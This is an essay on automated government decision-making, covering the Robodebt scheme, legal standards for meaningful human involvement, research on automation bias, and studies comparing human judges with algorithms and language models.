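From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, used a largely automated process to recover benefits that it thought people should not have received. The scheme, which journalists called Robodebt, did not use machine learning, and it is one of the best-documented failures of automated decision-making. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023. The blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the Commission's account of how the scheme worked.

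A computer compared the income people had reported to Centrelink with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. Unless people could explain the difference, the system spread the tax figure evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. If her employer gave the whole year as the period of work, the system divided her A$13,000 by 26, counted A$500 of income in every fortnight, including those in which she had earned nothing, and calculated that Centrelink had overpaid her.

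Centrelink had compared its records with tax data since 1991, but until Robodebt a mismatch only prompted an investigation. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, who worked for the Commonwealth Ombudsman, describe the older practice in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*. A compliance officer looked into each case, asked the person for payslips and, if those did not settle it, usually got payroll records from the employer. The officer could average annual earnings only after trying every other way to find the real figures. Officers handled about 20,000 cases a year, while the new system sent about 20,000 letters a week.

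Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves. The letters asked about earnings up to five years back, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Many people never got a letter because they had moved since they last claimed benefits. The system could add a 10 percent penalty. One witness, quoted in Parliament of Australia's *Challenging debts*, summed up the message as "Here's your debt; pay it or prove you don't owe it." The witness had a bill for $3,154.11 and could not find out how it was calculated, even with a freedom of information request.

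The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them, according to the judge who approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them, and the settlement lets some bereaved relatives and partners claim compensation. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but cancelled debts, refunds and compensation came to about A$2.4 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*.

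### Who answered for Robodebt, and when

Several members of the tribunal that heard appeals set debts aside because average income cannot prove what anyone earned in a given fortnight. The department obeyed each order but went on averaging everybody else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level. Human reviewers with real power therefore decided individual cases correctly without stopping the scheme.

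The Ombudsman asked for an explanation in early 2017, after newspapers reported false debts. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The Royal Commission found that the two departments deceived the Ombudsman's office about this warning. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the debts were accurate on the information available, and ministers cited his report when people questioned the scheme. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the department that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averages alone that November.

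The government promised refunds in May 2020, and a court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, never seen by the claimants' lawyers, that supported a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully. In June 2026 Beach approved up to A$475 million more in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

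Beach's reasons show how much easier it is to make an institution pay than to prove that a person is to blame. The claimants would have had to show that particular officials knew the scheme was unlawful, or did not care whether it was, and knew it would probably hurt people, or did not care whether it would. He thought this would have been difficult to argue, but once they had shown it, making the government liable for its officials would have been "smooth sailing". He was approving a settlement, so he made no finding against any official.

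Assigning blame took the longest. The Royal Commission criticised Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. Officials had told him that averaging would need a change in the law. Weeks later, a proposal went to Cabinet under his name that did not mention averaging and claimed that no change to the law was needed. The Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. It also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026.

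The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that two former senior officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading officials preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It clears the other four, including Morrison, of corruption. Morrison welcomed this in a statement on his website (2026) as a rejection of the Royal Commission's findings about his conduct, but the investigators were deciding only whether anyone had been corrupt. Reporting eleven years after the Cabinet decision, they sent neither official to prosecutors, partly because key admissions in their investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

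People involved in Robodebt knew enough and had enough control to be responsible for its harms, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. The system did simple arithmetic, and Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) argue in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that this made its harms entirely predictable. Those responsible were protected because so many people were involved, some of them concealed what they knew, and it is hard to prove what was in an official's mind. All of that could happen just as easily in a scheme without a computer.

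### Whether a person deciding each case would have prevented it

The Royal Commission considered "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. An officer who phoned the woman in the example would have learned within minutes that she had been out of work for half the year. Officers were also slow, which limited the damage. The department planned about 783,000 assessments for 2016–17, which would have taken 39 years at the old rate.

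But the department had already used staff to handle the cases, in a pilot and a manual stage in 2015, and they still raised debts from the tax figures when people did not reply. Only about 40 percent of people got in touch. The Royal Commission concluded that, if the pilot was any guide, 60 percent of the planned cases would end in debts that were probably wrong (reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). The staff who raised those debts were in the same position as a nurse with a printed table. Putting one of them in charge of each case would have changed little, except that angry claimants would have had a junior employee to blame.

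The old process worked better because officers had to find out what a person had actually earned before claiming money back. A machine could follow that rule too. Even a simple program could be set to issue no debt without fortnightly pay records, and a language model in 2026 could read the payslips, write to the employer and ask the woman on the telephone when she had lost her job. Nobody at the department wanted these checks, because most of the expected savings came from skipping them.

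Human staff could still object, which the software could not do. Centrelink workers warned that the data matching would produce false debts, and in January 2017 one of them took the story to a journalist. She also reported that officers could not check the system's results against evidence that people had already sent in. Within fifteen minutes of hearing about it, the minister for human services dictated a reply that ignored the point about false debts. The scheme ran for almost three more years. A workforce that can refuse or leak is a safeguard that an agency loses if it automates everything, but in this case the people in charge already had the warnings and carried on.

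Langford (2020) warns in *Taming the Digital Leviathan* against comparing automated welfare with an imaginary humane state, since welfare offices have long used rules and files to control and exclude people. He also notes that campaigners fought Robodebt with a website that automated complaints. A fairer comparison for Robodebt is what the same ministers and managers would have done with more clerks. They would probably have sent out fewer false debts, and more slowly.

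For automated decisions, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations on departments' websites, published algorithms that independent experts can examine, and a body to audit the decisions. It did not recommend that a person decide every case. It also wanted the public service commissioner to be able to investigate heads of agencies after they leave. In its response, the government promised to put humans "back at the centre of human services". In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney argues that such reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of the harm.

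Robodebt involved wrong decisions, whereas in the matched cases both women got the right one, so there is nobody to blame and nothing to correct or compensate. The woman with the machine's letter can still ask that someone answer for the decision. An official can do that after the machine has decided, provided he reads her file and is free to disagree. If he then defends the 32 hours, she has someone who answers for them, just as the other woman does. Susienka would still see a loss of recognition, which better accountability would not remove.

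## What counts as real human involvement

An official can answer for the woman's 32 hours only if he has read her file and is free to disagree with the machine. If he signs the letter without opening the file, the hours will still be right and the letter will look the same. Anyone who wants a human in the process therefore has to be able to tell whether that person is deciding or merely present. Lawyers call real participation in the decision "meaningful human involvement", which here means involvement by someone with the information, time, competence, authority and willingness to decide differently from the machine.

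### What the person needs

The Arkansas assessor lacked the authority to change the number, and Idaho's appeal officers lacked the expertise to question the formula. A Nevada referee with five minutes for each ruling lacks the time to think it through. The Australian minister in *Tickner v Chapman* had authority but had read only a summary. The official who listens and nods while the decision letter is already sealed in his drawer may lack only the willingness to reopen the decision.

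More of one condition does not make up for the lack of another. For example, giving a reviewer a whole afternoon with the file does not help if they are not allowed to change the result.

A competent human decision-maker has to be able to judge the software's output as well as use the software. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, was the first judge known to have written part of a judgment with ChatGPT, in 2023. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) recalls his explanation that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. People can lose the ability to meet that standard. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court justice, said lawyers learn by reading fifty cases and gradually sensing which ones matter, or by drafting a note that someone more experienced criticises in detail. Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling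 the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026) reports his fear that firms will hand this work to AI and end up with senior lawyers who cannot check it, which is why he suggested training some lawyers without AI.

The condition that the official be informed is harder to meet now that a language model can prepare the file. Suppose the model summarises a woman's case and leaves out that her hands are much worse at night. An intelligent official with plenty of time will read the summary and decide on 32 hours. He will have exercised real judgment, but on an incomplete account of her case. He needs access to what she wrote and a reason to read it.

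A willing reviewer would change the machine's figure if the file gave him reason to, though he will seldom find anything to change if the machine is excellent. You cannot tell from a single decision whether he is willing, but an agency could find out by slipping files with deliberately wrong answers into his pile. If he lets the planted errors through, he is not reviewing, however conscientious he feels. Airports run a similar test by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags to see whether the screener stops them.

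These conditions are a minimum. An official may meet all of them while feeling nothing about the woman, so Susienka would want more from him.

### Gates and switches

Engineers use the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to define them by what a person's contribution causes. Involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without the person, as when a computer acts only once somebody approves. It is corrective if the process produces a decision anyway but the person can stop or change it, as when a computer acts unless somebody vetoes the action within a minute. Baum and Laux think the person's role differs in kind between these two arrangements, whereas an older scale of automation placed them next to each other, as if the second just gave the machine slightly more power.

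This distinction concerns the causal role of a person's involvement, not its quality. A compulsory signature is a gate however routine it becomes, so the hurried Nevada referee is constitutively involved, while an attentive supervisor who recalls one letter in ten is only correctively involved. A gate does not guarantee a human decision in the sense used here, where a person settles the content, because the referee might simply be releasing what the machine has already settled.

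Baum and Laux ask, as a separate question, whether the person forms a judgment alongside the machine or through it. A radiologist can examine a mammogram herself and then look at what the software flagged. A surgeon who sees bone and tissue through an augmented-reality overlay has no separate view to compare it with. The overlay may improve the surgery, but it makes it hard for the surgeon to check the machine. An official who knows a case only from a model's summary has the same difficulty.

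Not every argument for human deciders requires a gate. If, as Tasioulas thinks, the state owes the woman a decision that somebody reached because of the reasons for it, then a person must be involved from the start and settle its content. A switch may be enough for answerability, or for hearing a plea, provided the plea reaches someone who can act on it. A corrective reviewer who steps in becomes a necessary cause of the new outcome, so a woman whose hours an appeals officer raises from 32 to 38 ends up with a human decision.

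A reviewer who looks at a correct result and leaves it alone has caused nothing. On Baum and Laux's account, their attention still matters, because they would not have let a wrong result stand. The woman with the machine's letter gains that assurance when a person confirms her 32 hours. The assurance is worth having, but it is not the same as having a person decide.

People can also correct a system in advance, for example by forbidding it to cut anyone's care by more than ten hours without approval. Baum and Laux think this may be the only workable kind of control where machines act too fast for anyone to follow. These limits give everyone some protection, but they don't require a person to consider each case.

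### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have been trying to write this distinction down for nearly fifty years.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What it demands of a person |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1978 | Assessments of someone's conduct that rest on an automated profile | Courts may not rely on the profile; officials and companies may not rely on it alone |
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Take part in deciding, unless a contract, a law or consent provides otherwise |
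| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Serious decisions without meaningful human involvement | Step in when the affected person asks; stricter limits for sensitive data |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Unfavourable decisions that a machine's output materially influenced | Reconsider on request, where commercially reasonable |
| California, SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal at work | Corroborate the machine's output before the employer acts on it |

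The French law barred courts from basing their view of a person's conduct even partly on an automated profile, but it let others, such as welfare offices and employers, do so if they also relied on something else. European legislators later adopted the looser rule. In *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* (2024), Sir Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, traces Article 22 to the French act.

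A company can try to escape Article 22 by having a clerk click "approve" and then saying that the decision no longer rests "solely" on automated processing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, expect most AI systems to fall outside Article 22 for reasons like this, which leaves the public knowing little about what the humans involved do.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The question became how much the outcome depended on the machine, rather than whether a person took the final step. Vos reads the case as leaving machine-assisted human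 decisions lawful, and many of them plainly are. But a bank whose staff almost always follow the score looks very much like the bank in the SCHUFA case.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which companies may automate decisions. The new wording would also have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The change needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Vos (2026) still quoted the old wording as current law in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, a lecture he gave in Sydney that August.

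Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a separate rule for systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that help judges apply the law. People must be able to oversee these systems effectively and stay aware of their own tendency to trust the output too much. Baum and Laux point out that this differs from Article 22 of the GDPR, which lawyers usually read as requiring a person to review a decision before it takes effect. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to correct errors, so a company could comply with either article and still break the other.

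Britain's 2025 act added the word "meaningful" to the definition, so a decision now counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. The act doesn't otherwise define the term, though ministers can make regulations about it. The act also relaxed the old restrictions by letting organisations automate serious decisions that don't use sensitive data, such as health data, if they inform people and let them object, contest the result and have a person intervene. Token human involvement is therefore less likely to count, but organisations also have less reason to use it. Home care depends on health data, so someone like Dobbs would still come under the stricter rules.

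Colorado's definition, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, is the most detailed. A reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". This covers nearly everything on the list above except time, and a trained reviewer with full authority who has to clear sixty files by evening will probably still default to the output.

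The act's definition of human review is stronger than the right it gives people to that review. A person who loses out can have this kind of review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so the expense of a careful reviewer is a ground for not providing one. Affected people cannot sue under the act, because only the attorney general enforces it. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaced a more demanding 2024 law weeks before that law was due to take effect.

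The act also exempts tools that people use solely to summarise or draft material for human review. This exemption is sensible for a program that puts a file in date order, but riskier for a language model that selects which of a woman's complaints to include, since a summary alone was enough to spoil the Australian minister's decision.

From July 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must first corroborate the result, and the employer cannot use a result that this person finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The statute does not define "primarily relies", as the National Law Review points out, but it requires the employer to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is $500 for each violation.

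A June 2026 draft would have required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). The version the governor signed on 30 September lets the reviewer corroborate the output using the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a man for long gaps between scans. His manager finds the gaps in the scanning log and confirms the recommendation. An investigator would have asked him about the gaps and might have learned that his scanner was broken. The signed version allows the manager to consult witness interviews or personnel files but doesn't require it. Legislators' other cuts included workers' rights to sue for damages and to obtain a copy of twelve months of their own data, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

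### How well people check machines

All these laws assume that a person who can overrule a machine will do so when it is wrong. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined that assumption in 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two disputed kinds of risk assessment in the United States. The least demanding banned only fully automated decisions, and the most demanding required meaningful human input. Few cited any evidence that oversight works. Green concludes that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies require, and that the policies then make faulty algorithms look respectable.

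Much of that research concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In a 1992 flight simulator study, pilots faced an engine fire, and a checklist told them to shut down the wrong engine. Although the cockpit instruments contradicted it, 75 percent of pilots with an automated checklist obeyed, compared with 25 percent of those with a traditional one. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) also cites a 2023 study in which wrong suggestions from software made radiologists at all levels of experience read mammograms less accurately. Expertise does not reliably protect against the bias. The less experienced radiologists followed the software more often, but in another study, experienced pilots were more likely to miss a problem that the system had not flagged.

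Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person never looks at evidence that contradicts the machine, from strong automation bias, in which the person sees the conflict and follows the machine anyway. An agency can reduce the weak kind by making reviewers open the original documents. That does less for a reviewer who finds the woman's letter about her hands, has doubts, and concludes that the system must have taken the letter into account.

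Language models may make the strong kind worse. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people accept a model's answer more readily when it comes with an explanation, whether or not the answer is correct. A risk score came with little or no explanation, so a doubtful official had to supply the reasons himself, whereas a language model gives him a page of good prose to argue against. However, the experiments mostly used checklists, alerts and predictions, so they indicate the likely direction of the effect for language models but not its size.

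Some people err in the other direction and reject a system's advice after seeing it make one mistake, even when it does better than they do. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. So a reviewer can do harm by changing right answers as well as by passing errors. Wilson and colleagues report an analysis by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding people made results worse where the AI was better than they were, but the combination helped where it was not. This is probably because people who are worse than the machine at a task are also poor at telling which of its answers to change. The finding weakens the common hope that a human reviewer provides the best of both, though how much accuracy is worth giving up to have a human decide is a separate question.

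Some designs seem more promising. Automation bias is stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. An agency could therefore have officials write down their own figure before they see the machine's. Jovchevski and colleagues favour tools that deliberately slow people down by asking them questions or giving them reasons to doubt the recommendation.

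Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of directing a reviewer's attention to doubtful cases. Suppose a model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. Entropy can measure the model's uncertainty. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability *p*, it is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when the chances are even. A probability of 90 percent gives about 0.47, and 60 percent gives about 0.97, so a lender who sets the limit at 0.9 would treat only the 60 percent applicant as doubtful. For that applicant, the system can either hide its prediction and leave the loan officer to decide unaided, or show the prediction with a yellow warning flag.

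Sargeant and colleagues prefer the flag on legal grounds, though they are unsure that it improves decisions, since people often misread information about uncertainty. They worry that if the prediction is hidden, members of groups with little data would go to unaided officers more often, because models tend to be less certain about them. These applicants would wait longer, and their result would depend more on which officer they got. Sargeant and colleagues regard this as a disadvantage that could amount to unlawful discrimination, whereas someone who thinks a human decision is a benefit would have to say that these applicants are getting more of it. Both views could be right about different decisions. Most loan applicants would rather have the money sooner than have an officer bear the moral weight of their application.

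An unchecked error is not always the reviewer's fault. Jovchevski and colleagues say that when operators have an unreasonable workload, their errors are not automation bias. They cite reports that Israeli analysts often spent only seconds on each target that the Lavender system proposed in Gaza. They argue that if those analysts had no time to verify anything, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system, not from a bias in its operators. By the same reasoning, training benefits officials to be more sceptical will not help if their office gives them five minutes a case.

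### A signature instead of a decision

Vos thinks cost will produce this situation almost everywhere. In his 2024 lecture he credited the point to Marc Clément, an administrative judge in Lyon, who had said that rules against automated decisions are easy to get round because a machine can do the calculations and then "advise" an official what to decide. Nobody will pay for officials to check thousands or millions of decisions about pensions, benefits or immigration, so an official will sign a long list that the machine has prepared, which need not break any law.

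Vos extends the argument to courts. If a machine can write a judgment in minutes and a judge would need weeks to check it, parties who trust the machine will not want to wait or pay for the check. By April 2026 he was saying that economics made it inevitable that machines would inform or direct routine judging, as reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Routine judicial decision-making "will be informed or directed by machines"*. The speech, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026), cites a French report that recommends considering algorithms for personal injury compensation.

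In Sydney he said that a judge who receives 1,000 decisions from a machine will end up approving its recommendations because of the pressure of time and money. Reviewing them would take the judge about 25 working weeks at an hour each, or about two weeks at five minutes each. A court that adopted the machine to save time would not pay for 25 weeks of review.

This is a prediction, and Vos thinks that courts in common law countries will move slowly at first. But it does not depend on judges being careless. It gets stronger as machines improve, because the more often the machine is right, the less a careful check seems to achieve. According to the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия*, Lord Sales also warned in November 2026 that the human in the loop could gradually become a rubber stamp because the machine is usually right.

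In a position statement for the judiciary of England and Wales, Birss, who is to succeed Vos, says that AI must not determine the outcome of a case, and that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Vos argues that people will stop following such rules once doing so becomes too burdensome, and the statement does not obviously address this. To do so, it would need to be accompanied by a limit on how many outputs a judge may approve in a day.

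Sundaresh Menon, Singapore's chief justice, would restrict what judges use AI for. According to the Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026), he thinks the case for AI is strongest when it gathers information, weaker when it analyses that information or proposes outcomes, and weakest when it formulates a judge's reasons. If AI only gathers information, the judge has no finished judgment to simply approve, but the AI's selection of information remains a problem.

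Vos has changed his mind about consent. In 2024 he thought requiring people's consent to automated decisions would serve no practical purpose, because companies would collect it as routinely as they collect consent to cookies. In 2026 his main safeguard for courts is that no machine should decide a case without the parties' "fully informed consent". The two positions are compatible if the parties are like those in his example, a scheme that the American Arbitration Association announced in December 2025 for small construction disputes between two companies. It offers an AI arbitrator, and a human arbitrator reviews each draft award. Companies with lawyers can refuse such an offer and go elsewhere. Someone who needs help to get out of bed, and who must choose between a quick answer from a machine and a wait of months for a nurse, is much more like someone clicking to accept cookies.

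### Someone to appeal to

A defender of imperfect reviewers can accept all of this and still say that people are better off with someone to appeal to, because a reviewer who catches only one mistake in three still helps a third of the people who would otherwise have lost out. Vos himself suggested in 2024 that being able to appeal to a human judge would make people more confident about machines that calculate pensions or damages.

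The reply is stronger for appeals than for routine approval, partly because there are fewer appeals. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year. Spending an hour on each would occupy about six full-time officials. If one person in twenty appeals, the agency can spend four hours on each appeal in a fifth of the total time, so the pressure Vos describes is much lower. The reviewer also has better material. In the simulator, the pilots had to notice for themselves that their instruments contradicted the checklist, whereas a person who appeals points out the contradiction and argues about it. That should help most with weak automation bias, in which nobody looks for contradictions, though I know of no experiment comparing the two situations directly.

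The value of an appeal depends on the reviewer's working conditions. Nebraska's reviewers had reversed no determinations by January 2026, but the original decisions may have been sound. An agency would therefore learn more by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them than by tracking the rate of reversal. An appeal also doesn't help people who never make one, and it doesn't satisfy anyone who thinks, like Tasioulas, that a person should have made the decision in the first place.

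Green objects that the reviewer may be the reason the algorithm is used. Adding even a mediocre reviewer is an improvement if the agency would have used the same algorithm without one. But if legislators allowed the algorithm because they were promised human oversight, the arrangement should be compared with the officials the algorithm replaced, and the mediocre reviewer may have made people worse off. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has on the decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. They call the arrangement humanwashing when there is no evident effect.

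Green would have agencies answer that question before the system starts. He proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency must justify its use of an algorithm in writing and produce evidence that any human reviewers it relies on can do the job. The public must then review and approve the justification before the agency may use the system. This would probably have exposed Robodebt's income averaging to outside lawyers at the start. But a woman whose case goes wrong under an algorithm that the public has properly approved would still need someone to appeal to.

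The human reviewer also needs a way to correct the system, not just individual cases. The tribunal members who set aside Robodebt debts one by one never had a way to correct the system that produced them.

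## How much a human decision should weigh against accuracy

In the matched cases both women get the same 32 hours, so having an official decide gives nobody a worse result. Real agencies seldom face such an easy choice. If the machine is more accurate than the staff, people who go to an official run a higher risk of a wrong answer, and anyone who values a human decision has to say how much extra risk it is worth.

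### The case for better decisions

Huq thinks a human decision should carry no weight against accuracy, at least for the decisions he has in mind. After rejecting the arguments for a right to a human decision, he tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. Someone who lost out because of a bad tool could demand a better one but not a human decision-maker.

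Huq starts from the fact that American law promises a process that keeps mistakes to an acceptable level across all cases, not a correct verdict in each one, even when the penalty is death. A claim to accuracy is therefore a claim about a decision-maker's overall record, and Huq thinks machines will often have the better record on tasks that both they and people can do. He cites a study of domestic violence cases in which following a model instead of the judges would have cut the share of repeat offenders among those released from 20 to 10 percent. If that result is typical, a right based on accuracy will often entitle people to a machine's decision.

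Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees with him in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He treats human judgment as another kind of algorithm and asks which kind does better. Where the machine does better, he sees at least an initial case against any right to the worse method. He expects that people may one day demand machine decisions instead of human ones. He cites eBay's automated tool for settling disputes as a sign of this, since its users are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. The comparison with government is weak, because an eBay customer mostly wants a refund and can shop elsewhere.

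Both men make an exception for value judgments. Huq thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, which include much of what courts do. His reason in 2020 was that engineers had to specify a machine-learning tool's goal completely before they could train it. Language models don't require this, so a defender of accuracy now has to extend the argument to sentencing or find another reason not to. The exception also covers more than it seems to, because even whether 32 hours of help is enough for Tammy Dobbs depends partly on facts about her hands and partly on what kind of life the programme ought to make possible.

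### Two judges in the same building

The argument for machines rests largely on how widely human judges can disagree. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag examined 140,000 asylum decisions by 225 American immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants, while another granted it to 88 percent.

TRAC, a research organisation that publishes immigration court records, points out that if a court assigns cases at random, each judge who hears enough of them gets roughly the same mix. Weaker cases would then not explain the gap between the two Miami judges. If both had decided the same 100 cases, they would have reached opposite results in at least 83. If each case had a right answer, one judge would have been wrong every time they differed. Together they would have made at least 83 mistakes in 200 decisions,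 so even a fairly inaccurate machine could be more accurate than the pair.

The gaps between judges have not closed since. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) lists one San Francisco judge who granted 4.8 percent of claims over about six years and another who granted 97.1 percent.

An agency that used one model for everybody would remove all or most of this kind of luck, though *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) found that a model may answer the same hard question differently on different attempts. Consistent decisions can still be wrong. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), 279 immigration judges resigned or lost their jobs over two fiscal years, and the Trump administration appointed many new ones. In June 2026 the courts denied 94 percent of asylum claims. Of the 130 judges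 who had decided cases throughout the previous six years, three-quarters were denying a larger share than at the start. When judges deny nearly every claim, their decisions can't differ much, but that alone doesn't show that the judges have become more accurate. The government needed two years and hundreds of dismissals and appointments to change the bench, but it might change a single model's decisions with only a new set of instructions.

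### Who gets more cases right

The best-known evidence that machines can beat judges is a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, put in the context of later work. The judges had only to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. Their predictions are hard to check because nobody can know what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers partly overcame this problem because the court had assigned cases at random to strict and lenient judges, so they could often see how people whom a strict judge would have jailed behaved after a lenient judge released them.

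In a simulation reported in "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions", an algorithm's choices could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent. The judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so high-risk defendants facing minor charges tended to be released. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their general policy without their day-to-day inconsistency.

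Later work has made the evidence less clear. The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about judges' aims and estimated that at least a fifth of them made systematic mistakes. Letting a model decide where those mistakes occurred improved outcomes, but whether letting it decide every case did so depended on how one weighed crime against detention. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the comparisons between people and machines mixed overall. They also report that the tools American courts use before trial give a higher risk score to a defendant who went on to offend or abscond than to one who did not between 64 and 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

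*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a score called the Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about a defendant's age and record. In about half of the hearings, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation based on the score. This brought the judge's decisions a little closer to the recommendation but made them no more accurate. Following the score alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, because it would have meant requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. A language model tested in the judge's place also did worse than the judge.

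The two findings can both be true. The 2018 algorithm was a much more elaborate model than the Wisconsin score, and the Wisconsin judge may have been better than average or have learned something in the courtroom that was not in the file. Whether software or a person decides better depends on the particular tool and the particular people, so the bail study alone does not prove that an agency's software beats its own staff.

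Predicting what someone will do is only one kind of decision. A benefits office mostly applies rules to facts, and the recent research on that task concerns language models. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment, varying whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The model followed precedent and was unaffected by sympathy for the defendant, which swayed the judges. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a second experiment, about which state's law governs a dispute. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or law wrong, while the models made no mistakes. Posner was not sure this counts in the models' favor because, he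 said, law students also apply rules strictly and few people want them as judges.

However, *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which some models, judging whether someone had broken a rule, responded to both its wording and its purpose, much as people do. But *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports poor results for three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's procurement appeals chamber. Although one of them, GPT-4.1, extracted details such as dates and parties almost perfectly, the models' legal analysis was right less than 40 percent of the time on average. Newer models have overtaken all three, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a system an agency could buy today would perform.

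A more lasting problem may be that models make the same errors. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* tested three models on cases that had split judges, and the models agreed with one another more often than with the courts. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with people on 25 questions a juror might face about what is legally reasonable. The models' answers generally tracked people's but varied less, leaned towards governments and corporations, and were closest to those of older, educated white men. A small tilt towards governments matters more when someone is contesting a government's decision about home care than when neighbours are in a dispute.

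### An invented benefits office

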